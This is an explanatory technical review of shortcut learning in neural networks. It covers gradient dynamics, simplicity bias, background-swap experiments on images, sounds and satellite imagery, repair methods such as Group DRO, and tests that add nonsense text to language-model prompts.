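Before training, the network gives each animal a probability of about 50%. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so each photograph pushes the network's score towards that answer with a strength of 1 minus the probability. Each push starts at about 0.5, which makes about 500 across the 1,000 photographs. The push increases the weight the network gives to every property that would have raised the right score, so a photograph of a cow on grass increases the weight of both the cow's shape and the grass.

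Suppose the network learns the background first. Its loss is then lowest when it is 95% confident in the animal that usually goes with the background. Each of the 950 matching photographs then pushes with a strength of only 0.05, for a total of 47.5. Each of the 50 exceptions pushes with a strength of 0.95, which also totals 47.5. The two groups push the background's weight in opposite directions, so it stops changing. Both groups still push the network towards the animal's shape, but with a total strength of 95 instead of 500.

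Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) show in *Complexity Matters* that if the background matches the label in a share p of the images and the network has already learned the best background-only rule, the push towards learning the core feature falls to 4p(1 − p) of its normal strength.

| Images with matching background | Accuracy of background-only rule | Push from matching images | Push from exceptions | Total, compared with the start |
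|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 250 | 250 | 100% |
| 800 | 80% | 160 | 160 | 64% |
| 950 | 95% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 19% |
| 990 | 99% | 9.9 | 9.9 | 4% |

The matching photographs also still teach the network about the animal, along with the 50 exceptions. Each exception pushes 19 times as hard as a matching photograph, but the matching photographs together supply half of the total push. When the background matches only half the time, it does not help identify the animal, and the push towards the animal keeps its full strength.

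A push at 19% of its normal strength is still in the right direction, so the network should eventually learn the animal's shape. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, which supplied unlimited fresh examples, small networks learned the core feature perfectly even when the spurious feature matched 99% of the time. Real collections are finite, however, and a large network can instead memorise the 50 exceptions one by one. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier evidence that large image networks can memorise even random labels. Once memorised, the exceptions also stop pushing the network towards the animal's shape.

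*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes the same weakening of the gradient and demonstrates it with points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. After a small shift opened a narrow gap between the classes, the network used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change this. Ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting, however, if the dominant feature stays reliable in use.

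### Simplicity bias

We assumed in the example that the network learns the background first. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules before complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler the fewer straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. One piece is enough if all the positive examples lie to the right of zero and all the negative ones to the left, but the boundary needs four if the two classes alternate in five bands along a line.

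One experiment used a dataset with 50 features, one simple and 49 complex (the five-band kind), any of which was enough to classify every example correctly. It tested which features a trained network used by replacing a feature's values with values picked at random from other examples. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the network to guessing, but scrambling all 49 complex features at once made no difference to its answers. The network relied on the simple feature even when there were 249 complex ones. Networks could learn the complex features, since those trained without the simple one did so and scored 100%.

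The same happened with images. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, always pairing 0 with a car and 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks trained on these pairs relied only on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Another of their datasets resembles the cows and camels example. A network could reach at most 95% accuracy using the simple feature, but 100% using any one of the complex features. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. They scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training examples, so they must have memorised most of those they could not classify using the simple feature.

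Scrambling the complex features also left the networks' confidence unchanged. By analogy, a network that relies on grass could label a camel on grass as a cow with the same confidence it has for a real cow on grass. A run-time monitor that checks only confidence would then miss the error.

Shah and colleagues designed the features in these experiments to differ sharply in simplicity. They hypothesise that real spurious features are simple in the same sense, but this is hard to test because we can't easily count the straight pieces needed to recognise, for example, grass.

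Qiu and colleagues tested the role of simplicity with features they could adjust. In one version, a feature depended on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs were −1, so a network had to combine all of those inputs to use it. When the spurious feature matches the answer 95% of the time, training initially pushes the network towards it only a tenth less strongly than if it always matched. Complexity has a far larger effect. Each further input that the network has to combine divides the initial push by roughly √n, where n is the total number of inputs. With 100 inputs, a core feature that combines two more inputs than the spurious one starts with about a hundredth of the push.

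Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature slowed down learning of the core feature. In another version, where a network could learn each feature in small steps, it learned both at the same time. So networks often learn a shortcut first because it is simpler, but they don't always finish learning it before they start on the core feature.

### The XOR proof

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove how the whole process unfolds in one artificial task. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The right answer is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called XOR ("exclusive or"). Neither of these numbers alone helps predict the answer. The third number matches the answer in a fraction p of the examples, and the remaining numbers are random noise.

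The network has two layers of adjustable weights and uses ReLU units. Both layers are trained together in the ordinary way, with a fresh batch of examples at each step. Most earlier proofs about shortcuts assumed that the network was approximately linear or that its layers were trained one at a time.

Each unit has a weight on every input and an output weight that determines which answer the unit supports. In a very short opening phase, every unit's weight on the third number takes the same sign as its output weight. From then on, the unit supports whichever answer the third number indicates, and its weight on that number grows exponentially, by a roughly fixed proportion at each step. The weights that detect XOR also grow in proportion to their size, but each step adds a further amount that is smaller for XOR than for the third number, by a factor of about √d. The network soon gives the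 third number as its answer for almost every input.

The next phase takes up most of the training. The network is right about the matching examples by a growing margin, γ, and wrong about the exceptions by a similar margin. As γ grows, the effect of the matching examples on the weights shrinks roughly as e^(−γ), and there are too few exceptions to make up for it. The growth of the XOR weights slows by the same factor, so the network learns XOR more slowly as the shortcut gets stronger. After the network has seen about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if the third number were random, its accuracy approaches 100% on the matching examples and 0% on the exceptions as d increases.

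The proof requires a wide enough network, small random starting weights and large batches. Its most restrictive assumption is that the share of exceptions shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs, d, grows. A fixed share, such as the 5% in the cow and camel photographs, does not meet this condition. The first part of the proof, in which the network comes to rely on the shortcut, still holds.

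With a fixed share, the exceptions eventually push back. The weight on the third number overshoots its point of balance and starts to shrink, which weakens the suppression. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with 100 inputs and enough exceptions, several units began to detect XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut. For a single idealised unit, they calculate how long the XOR signal takes to overtake the shortcut:

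time ≈ log(√γ* / s₀) / [2p(1 − p)γ*], with γ* = log(p / (1 − p))

Here s₀ is the initial strength of the XOR signal, and γ* is the margin at which the pushes on the shortcut balance out. Cutting the exceptions from 5% to 1% makes the wait about three times as long, and cutting them from 5% to 0.1% makes it more than twenty times as long.

### Learning features that have nothing to do with the answer

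Networks can also fail on new backgrounds when the background was uncorrelated with the right answer in training, and so wasn't a spurious feature in the usual sense. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows how a network can learn such a background anyway.

Suppose cows and camels appear equally often on every background, and the brightness of the background averages 0.5 for both. A ReLU unit that has started to respond to cows is on when the picture shows a cow, and training then adds a little of the whole picture, including the background, to the unit's weights. A camel on the same background would subtract the same amount of background if the unit were on, but the unit is off for camels, and a unit's weights do not change while it is off. The background therefore builds up in the weights along with the cow.

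In a network without ReLUs, every unit stays on for both animals, so +0.5 and −0.5 cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove that two-layer ReLU networks accumulate background features in this way and that linear networks do not.

This does no harm as long as the backgrounds stay similar. But if the background values fall far enough, the unit's total drops below zero and the unit switches off, so its information about the cow is lost too. In the theorem, background values lie between 0 and 1 in the training distribution, where the error is close to zero, and between −1 and 0 in the test distribution, where the error stays large. The network is extrapolating on the test distribution, because no training image had negative background values. The theorem does not predict failure when familiar backgrounds appear in new combinations with the animals.

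Zhang and colleagues also trained large networks to reproduce the internal values of CLIP, a pre-trained image model of the same design that copes well with many distribution shifts. The new networks did about as well as CLIP on ordinary test images, but on changed versions of ImageNet they gained only about half of CLIP's advantage over standard networks. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain the gap, since any in CLIP's internal values should affect CLIP and the new networks similarly.

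That argument is not conclusive. If cows mostly stand on grass in the pictures used to train a new network to copy CLIP, the network could learn to predict CLIP's internal values for "cow" from the grass, a shortcut that CLIP lacks. The experiment does show that training a network to imitate good internal values is not enough to make it robust.

### Which layers take part

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for the parts of a network responsible for shortcuts. They divided each of four image networks into six blocks of layers, then trained some blocks on clean images and others on images with a shortcut, such as a clearly visible handwritten digit in the corner that matched the class. They compared errors on clean test images to measure how much each block contributed.

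The shortcuts raised both networks' error on clean images. When the digit matched in 15 of every 16 training images, the error of VGG-11, an older network, rose from 7% to 26%. When it matched in 127 of every 128, the error rose to 52%. For ConvNeXt-T, a newer network, error rose from 2% to 5% in the first case and to 12% in the second.

Several blocks were responsible. Earlier ones generally encoded the spurious feature, and later ones lost the core feature. The digit was encoded mostly in the early or middle blocks. But in photographs of faces, where gender correlated with hair colour, the second-to-last block contributed most of the encoding, so whether the encoding happens early depends on the shortcut.

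The loss of core features was more consistent. In the runs with the strongest shortcuts, training only the last layer on clean images recovered 67% to 88% of the lost accuracy. The researchers call the loss "forgetting", which is a little misleading because much of the information about the object was still in the earlier layers and the last layer wasn't using it. These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, though, so they started with useful features. A network trained from scratch may have less to recover.

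### When networks move away from a shortcut

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose that the timing depends on weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They argue that shortcuts need larger weights than rules based on the object, so steady shrinking eventually drives the network from one to the other. The predicted delay is proportional to

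(1 / ηλ) · log(V_shortcut / V_object)

where η is the size of each training step, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and each V is the sum of squared weights for that kind of rule. Weak decay should leave the shortcut in place, moderate decay should produce a late switch, and strong decay should prevent learning.

One experiment tested this on small photographs in ten classes, each with its own border colour. Accuracy on photographs without borders was 78% when half the borders matched their class, 75% when 80% matched, 59% when 95% matched, and 10%, or chance, when all of them matched. This fits the cow and camel example, where training gives the network less reason to learn the object as exceptions to the background cue run out. The result would make sense without any theory of weight decay.

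The evidence for weight decay itself is mixed. In a small network, weak decay gave 58% to 69% accuracy on clean photographs and moderate decay only 55% to 58%, the reverse of the prediction. The delay did not follow the formula either. A larger network, ResNet18, did best with moderate decay, at 78%, but a version with a different normalisation method reached only 50.5%, even though its weights shrank just as much. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, worst-group accuracy stayed below 10% at every setting. The theory is also inconsistent, because its main definition gives shortcuts larger weights, but part of its explanation for why networks learn them first assumes smaller ones.

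Li and colleagues used coloured digits to study when a network learns each feature. Their network learned the colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. Smaller batches reduced its reliance on colour, while adding random noise to the images increased it. Their theory predicts that updates computed from the whole dataset favour the colour shortcut, but it assumes that the network has already formed separate parts for colour and digit.

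### Telling the explanations apart

Simplicity bias, the weakening push and the XOR proof fit together as one explanation. Training initially pushes the network harder towards the simpler feature, and as the network succeeds with that feature, the push towards the others weakens. The layer study is compatible with this explanation, but it distinguishes networks that never learned the core feature, as in the XOR proof, from networks that learned it but don't use it. Retraining only the last layer on images with balanced backgrounds can help tell these cases apart, because accuracy should recover only if the network had already learned the core feature.

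Feature contamination can occur in the same network as a shortcut, but experiments can help distinguish them. Suppose engineers train a network on cows and camels whose backgrounds match the animal only half the time. The weakening push then doesn't favour the background. If the network still fails, but only when background values go far beyond the training range, contamination is a plausible cause. Replacing the ReLUs with linear units should then remove the problem, whereas a linear network can still learn a shortcut if the background matches the answer.

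The accounts also seem to disagree about individual units. Qiu and colleagues found that separate groups of units learned the core and spurious features, while in Zhang and colleagues' theory a single unit mixes object and background. This may be because the irrelevant inputs in Qiu and colleagues' data were +1 and −1 equally often, so their contributions would mostly average out, whereas Zhang and colleagues' background values were always positive in training. If so, subtracting the average from each background feature before training should weaken contamination.

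Weight decay may affect the timing, but it isn't essential, because LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulated networks learned XOR without it. A network may also keep a shortcut after it learns the core feature. Qiu and colleagues' networks kept the spurious feature when it often matched the answer, and gradually lost it when it matched only about 60% of the time. Researchers can check whether a network still encodes the background by training a new last layer to predict the background instead of the object. If the new layer succeeds, the network still encodes the background, even if its answers no longer depend on it.

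## Experiments that change the background of images and sounds

Many books and lectures about neural networks repeat a story that probably never happened, according to Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. In the story, an army trained a network to find tanks in photographs, and it did so perfectly. Then someone noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Gwern, a writer who spent years looking for the story's origin, collected versions that go back to 1992 and contradict each other. In some, the network relied on the weather, and in others on the angle of the shadows or the way a laboratory developed two rolls of film. The network sorts American tanks from Russian ones in one version and real tanks from plywood ones in another. Gwern thinks the story grew out of a question that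 Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about some early research. The researchers had chosen their photographs in a way that avoided the problem.

In a similar story, a network told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture. The network was real, but Gwern points out that its makers trained it badly on purpose, to see whether people would notice the fault when shown an explanation of its answers. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists it as an example without mentioning that the bad training was deliberate.

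Even a true story of this kind would be weak evidence, because photographs from two different days differ in many ways. Experimenters avoid this problem by changing only an object's surroundings and measuring how far accuracy falls. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, lists backgrounds, textures and secondary objects as typical spurious features. Backgrounds are probably the easiest of these to change, since an experimenter can cut an object out of one picture and paste it into another.

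### From camera traps to pasted birds

The best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and used networks that are now old. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) used pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. Networks trained on pictures from a few locations had to find and name animals at new ones. They did poorly, especially at naming. Beery, Morris and Yang write in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019) that accuracy sometimes falls "catastrophically" in a new region, and they blame both the changed background and species that were missing from the training pictures. Testing at new locations therefore shows that accuracy doesn't carry over, but not how much of the loss is due to the background.

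*Noise or Signal* (2020) isolated the background by swapping it. The experimenters cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and made two test sets. In Mixed-Same, each object appears on a background from its own class, and in Mixed-Rand on a background from a class picked at random. The measure of reliance is

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

The drop in accuracy from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand measures the effect of the wrong background. Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs would also count any accuracy lost to the traces that cutting and pasting leave. If a network scores 95% on the originals, 90% on Mixed-Same and 78% on Mixed-Rand, pasting accounts for 5 points of the loss and the wrong background for 12. The networks in the experiment lost accuracy on random backgrounds, which shows that they use background information even when the object is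 in full view. They could also often name the class from the background alone, with the object removed, but this shows only that backgrounds contain usable information.

A third kind of test removes the scene, so that it can neither help nor mislead the network. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) describes pictures of cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or random noise. However, an animal on solid black is also an unfamiliar input.

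Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes the training pictures as well as the test pictures. It consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water. In training, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the number of training images in each of the four groups:

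| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy across the four groups. When Roder and Schweighofer trained a standard network in the ordinary way, it got 93.6% of all test images right but only 74.9% in its worst group. Its training images included 240 exceptions, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, which made up only 5% of the total. When they trained the network without these exceptions, overall accuracy fell to 68.4% and worst-group accuracy to 33.4%. This fits the account of training in which a few exceptions do much to make the network learn the core feature.

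Average accuracy can hide this weakness. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on smaller and smaller random samples of Waterbirds. Average accuracy stayed high even with very small samples, but worst-group accuracy dropped substantially.

The dataset also has a labelling error. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), the original script looked for words such as "tern" anywhere in a species' name, so it labelled the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds. With correct matching, waterbirds make up 21.1% of the pictures instead of about 23%, so roughly one "waterbird" in twelve was a landbird. The paper also describes a corrected version in which every test bird appears in every group, so differences between groups can't come from some birds being harder to recognise than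 others.

### Sounds with a changed background

In a recording, the background overlaps with the sound of interest, so nobody can crop it out. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) built a benchmark by mixing target sounds from five public collections, such as a cough or a pig, with unrelated background sounds, such as a vacuum cleaner or church bells. They made the background 8 decibels quieter than the target, about the average difference in noisy everyday places. Annotators checked that both sounds were audible and distinct, and the benchmark has 16,378 mixtures.

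The task is few-shot classification, in which a system gets only one or five labelled examples of each sound and must then classify new recordings. In the matched test, each sound has the same kinds of background as in its labelled examples. In the changed test, it can have backgrounds that accompanied other sounds. For example, if the labelled cough recordings had church bells in the background and the labelled pig recordings had a siren, a new cough recording might have a siren.

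The simplest method here, the prototype method, averages the network's internal values over the labelled examples of each sound and assigns a new recording to the nearest average. With five examples per sound, the results were:

| Network and method | Matched backgrounds | Changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Small four-layer network, prototypes | 71.9% | 61.2% |
| CLAP, a large audio model, prototypes | 95.3% | 87.0% |
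| Qwen2-Audio-7B, a large audio model, prototypes | 94.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B, Proto-LP | 98.2% | 96.7% |

The large models were far more accurate overall but lost almost as many points as the small one. The researchers did not retrain these models, so the planted pairings could not have changed the models' weights. The shortcut arose when the method compared new recordings with a few labelled examples that shared a background. With the small network and the prototype method, adding examples widened the gap from 2.3 points with one example per sound to 10.8 with five, perhaps because further examples with the same backgrounds reinforced the link.

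Abu Ayoub and colleagues also tested recordings of the target sounds with no background. Accuracy on these was higher than with changed backgrounds but lower than with matched ones. So familiar backgrounds had helped the systems, and changed backgrounds had caused errors.

The results for the large models don't support the paper's explanation that the background mostly changes the length of the vector of internal values and not its direction. If so, methods that compare only directions should lose little, but Baseline++, which compares directions, lost 8.7 points with CLAP, against 8.5 for the ordinary version. Proto-LP lost the least, 1.5 to 2.6 points across four large models. It sorts all the new recordings together and uses the similarities among them, which a device that has to identify one sound at a time cannot do.

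### Buildings moved to another street

After a disaster, relief agencies use networks to estimate from satellite images which buildings are damaged. Damaged buildings tend to be near each other, so a network can score well by judging the surrounding area instead of the building itself. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested nine models for this shortcut in *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*, using a benchmark with 53,850 test buildings. Each model missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among mostly intact ones. Such buildings are rare in the benchmark, so these misses barely affected the overall scores.

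To test whether isolated damage is simply harder to see, the researchers copied 500 intact and 500 damaged buildings, with their pixels unchanged, onto vacant ground in other neighbourhoods in both the "before" and "after" images. They tested seven of the models and excluded floods from the reported results. The models called intact buildings damaged in 73% to 87% of cases when they stood among heavily damaged ones, but called damaged buildings damaged in only 11% to 23% of cases when they stood among intact ones. When the researchers removed a building and left only its damaged surroundings, the models still assigned damage to the empty site in 56% to 89% of cases.

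A control experiment makes it unlikely that the pasting itself caused the models' errors. The researchers trained another model on crops that showed only the building and a narrow rim, then tested it on the same relocated buildings. It wrongly classified 4% to 5% of the intact buildings as damaged and correctly classified 90% to 91% of the damaged ones. The pasted pixels therefore contained enough information to judge the building, but the surroundings overrode that information in the other models.

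The neighbourhood shortcut doesn't explain all the errors. The model given only the building still missed 38% to 46% of the destroyed buildings that really stood in intact streets, six or seven times its miss rate for destroyed buildings in destroyed streets. Guo and colleagues suggest that isolated damage is too rare in the training data, and that it may look different from the debris of a flattened district.

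### Three repairs and what each one needs to know

The first repair, Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), trains the network to lower the loss of its worst group instead of the average loss:

worst-group loss = max over groups g of the average loss in g

Group DRO gives each group a weight and raises it when that group's loss is high, so the 56 waterbirds on land can count for as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land. A large network could still lower the loss by memorising those 56 pictures, so engineers also use strong weight decay and stop training early. The method needs a group label for every training image, here the type of bird and the type of background. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, call this a strong assumption, since someone has to know the spurious feature and record it thousands of times.

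Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer, using a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. This can work only if the earlier layers have already learned to detect the bird. Tsoy and Konstantinov's results suggest that pre-trained networks often meet this condition. Only the small set needs group labels, but it must include exceptions, preferably ones the network has not trained on.

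Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, creates training pictures that break the usual pairing of bird and background. A person first marks which squares of a coarse grid contain the bird in 287 pictures, and a second network learns from these marks to find the bird in all the others. An image generator then fills the hole that the bird leaves in each background. The birds are pasted onto randomly chosen backgrounds, and the classifier is trained on the results. The method requires no background labels and no original pictures of waterbirds on land. However, someone must know in advance that the misleading cue is in the background, and the method would not remove a watermark printed across the bird itself.

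Roder and Schweighofer compared all three on Waterbirds, once with the 240 exceptions in the training data and once without them:

| Training method | Worst-group accuracy with exceptions | Worst-group accuracy without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Retraining the last layer | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | about 93% | 92.2% |

All three repairs help when the data includes exceptions to the usual pairing of class and background. Without such exceptions, Group DRO and last-layer retraining do worse than ordinary training, because two of the four groups are empty and have no examples to reweight.

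The quality of the filled-in backgrounds hardly matters. Filling the hole with the picture's average colour lowered accuracy by only about two points. Finding the whole bird matters more. When the researchers marked only squares that the bird filled completely, performance fell sharply, probably because parts of the bird stayed in the backgrounds. Generic ways of varying the training pictures, such as blending two pictures together and altering colours, reduced performance. When the training pictures included no exceptions, these methods lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%.

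Large general-purpose models do not reliably solve the problem either. CLIP, with no training on Waterbirds, scored 31.5% in its worst group. Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, scored 70.6% when prompted to ignore the background, and much less without the prompt. But on a different benchmark, with four breeds of dog on six backgrounds, CLIP beat every specially trained network in several of the tests. Roder and Schweighofer attribute this to the many dog pictures in its pre-training data.

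### Which gains hold up

Delzer and Bender tested Group DRO and last-layer retraining under harder conditions. They ran nine tests on five image collections, none of them Waterbirds, using four of the collections in two versions each. Eight of the tests had only 800 training images, with just 8 in each rare group. The cues included background brightness, a watermark on photographs of faces, and the colour cast that different hospitals' equipment gave to tissue images.

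Group DRO and last-layer retraining each improved worst-group accuracy in eight of the nine tests, but the size of the gain varied widely. Averaged over the nine tests, worst-group accuracy was 22% before any repair, 36% after retraining the last layer and 48% after Group DRO. These accuracies are much lower than those on Waterbirds. Some gains were negligible, such as on one version of the watermarked faces, where retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 1.0% to 1.5%.

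In most cases, retraining the last layer barely changed its weights, mainly because the networks had memorised the exceptions. Delzer and Bender had no spare images, so they retrained the layer on 32 images from the original training data, and the network usually classified all 32 correctly already. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that separate images would probably have helped. Their results for ovarian follicles, where the network had to judge a follicle's stage of growth and the misleading cue was its size, support this explanation. Each group supplied 93 images for retraining, the network had not memorised them all, and worst-group accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.8%.

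A more elaborate method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, did best on average, at 63%. An image generator alters each picture slightly until the network changes its answer. An expert then judges whether the object itself has changed. If it hasn't, the altered picture goes into the training data with its original label. In the test, the expert was another network trained on balanced data, which real users would not have. Bender also helped invent this method, so a test by an unconnected group would be more convincing. On one version of the tissue images, the method lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

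In practice, group labels are often missing. Delzer and Bender tried to recover them with software that groups images by which parts influenced the network's answer. It gave usable labels in only five of the nine tests. On the faces where the cue was gender, it sorted them by background colour instead. Choosing the best settings was also close to guesswork, because in most tests each rare group had only two validation images.

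Results on other benchmarks are also a reason not to choose a repair by its Waterbirds score alone. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand.

Repairs that use pasted pictures may also teach a network to recognise pasting. Guo and colleagues tested a damage model that other researchers had retrained on pictures of single damaged buildings pasted into intact streets. The retrained model found 88% of the pasted buildings, but it was no better than before at judging real buildings that differed from their neighbours. Waterbirds uses pasted pictures for both training and testing, so AutoBackSwap's 92% may overstate how well the method would work on ordinary photographs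 of birds.

### Planted cues and useful context

Experimenters choose how strong to make a planted cue, and they have a reason to make it strong, because there is nothing to repair if the network ignores it. For *Peel, Don't Whack*, the experimenters added a watermark to the Waterbirds pictures as a second misleading cue. The first version was faint and had little effect by itself, so they adjusted it. Even then, by their measure, the watermark influenced the network only about 0.6 times as much as the background did, and both influenced it less than the bird did.

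In Delzer and Bender's tests, the follicle collection was the only one whose cue the researchers had neither planted nor strengthened. Before any repair, worst-group accuracy was 48% on the follicles and 1% to 12% on the collections where the cue was a watermark or the brightness of the background. The comparison isn't fair, because exceptions to the cue were more common among the follicles, making up 17% to 20% of each class, against 2% in the most lopsided classes of the other collections. Even so, results with planted cues are a poor guide to how much a particular network in use relies on the surroundings.

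Cues that occur naturally can be strong too. Damage was naturally clustered in the satellite images, and the models followed the neighbourhood most of the time. How much this matters depends on the disaster. In the benchmark's events other than floods, 10% of the damaged buildings had mostly intact surroundings, compared with 43% in the Turkish town of İslahiye after the earthquakes of February 2023.

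However, context is often good evidence. If a photograph is too blurred to show what kind of bird it contains, and waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, a guess based on the background will be right 95% of the time as long as the pattern in the training data holds. A network that ignores the background will be right only half the time. This loss of accuracy doesn't show up on a test set in which the pattern no longer holds. For example, Roder and Schweighofer's average accuracy does not weight the groups by how common they were in training, so using the background where it helps raises the average only a little.

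In the satellite study, Guo and colleagues measured how much removing context lowered macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare levels of damage as much weight as common ones. A model given the surroundings scored 0.785, and one given only the building and its rim scored 0.744. The drop was 0.09 for floods and only 0.01 for other disasters. This is because the benchmark counts a building surrounded by water as damaged even if its walls and roof are intact, so the surroundings are part of the core feature for floods.

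Guo and colleagues therefore combined each existing model with two new ones. The first takes only the building as input, and the second also takes its surroundings. In about half of the second model's training examples, the researchers replaced the surroundings with those of another building so that the model would learn not to rely on them. The computer multiplies the three models' probabilities for each level of damage and picks the level with the highest product. Suppose the existing model gives an intact building in a ruined street a 70% chance of being damaged, while the other two give it 10% and 40%. The product for "damaged" is 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.028 and the product for "intact" is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.162, so the answer is "intact".

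With this addition, overall scores rose slightly for all nine models. Moving an intact building into a ruined neighbourhood changed the prediction to "damaged" in 40% to 69% fewer cases. For floods, the researchers use the existing model without the two added ones.

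## Experiments that add irrelevant text to language-model prompts

A language model reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and predicts the tokens that should come next. Engineers cannot set a range for this input as they can for a pump's temperature, because a token's number only gives its place on the list and does not measure anything. They also cannot screen out unlisted tokens, since everything a user types breaks down into tokens already on the list. A check that rejected unfamiliar combinations of tokens would reject nearly every long prompt, because a list of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens, and almost every long prompt that people write is new. The one simple limit is length, because each model accepts only a certain number of tokens at once.

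Adding irrelevant text to a prompt changes what surrounds a question without changing the right answer, so it is the closest counterpart to pasting a bird onto a different background. But in most of the Waterbirds training pictures the background matched the answer, so a network that relied on the background was using a shortcut. Random text has never been associated with any particular answer, so if it causes an error, the model depends on what surrounds the question but has not necessarily learned a shortcut.

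### Nonsense words before a question

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, made up 10,000 nonsense words from random letters, such as "grfogdm" and "qzdk", and used them to build ten texts of 10,000 tokens each. They put these texts in front of questions from MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many disciplines) and SimpleQA (questions with short factual answers). Eight models answered each question 20 times without nonsense and 20 times with it, twice with each of the ten texts. The researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, or set it to the lowest level for models that always reason.

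For question i, the change in accuracy is

Δᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ − sᵢ₀

where sᵢ₀ is the chance of a right answer to the question alone, sᵢⱼ is the chance with text j in front of it, and M is the number of texts. The researchers summarise the changes over all N questions in two ways:

instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

worst-tail degradation = −(1/m) Σ Δᵢ, summed over the m questions with the largest falls

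They set m to a tenth of N. Instability ignores whether a change helps or hurts, while worst-tail degradation gives the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions. A made-up example with three questions shows why an average can miss both:

| Question | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after nonsense | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | −40 |
| B | 30% | 70% | +40 |
| C | 80% | 80% | 0 |
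| Average | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 |

The average does not move, but instability is 26.7 points, and the worst-affected third of the questions lost 40 points.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of how often a model gets a question right. If the true rate is 50% with and without nonsense, two sets of 20 answers will still differ by about 13 points on average. Instability counts all such differences as positive, and the worst tenth of questions will include some whose scores fell only by chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated how large the two measures would be if the nonsense had no effect. They drew both sets of answers at random from those given without nonsense, repeated this 1,000 times, and subtracted the average result from the real one. For Mistral Large 3 on GPQA, this lowered the worst-tail loss from 65.3 points to 53.2. For GPT-5.5, the loss fell from 28.9 points to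 12.2.

As a check, the researchers also picked the worst tenth using half of the answers and measured the loss on the other half. The losses were slightly larger than the published ones in 31 of 32 cases, so the published figures are probably not exaggerated. The estimates are still imprecise. By this method, GPT-5.5's loss on GPQA was 15.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9 to 24.4.

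The table gives each model's largest value on any of the four benchmarks, in percentage points and after the correction for noise:

| Model | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Loss in worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | −1.1 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
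| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
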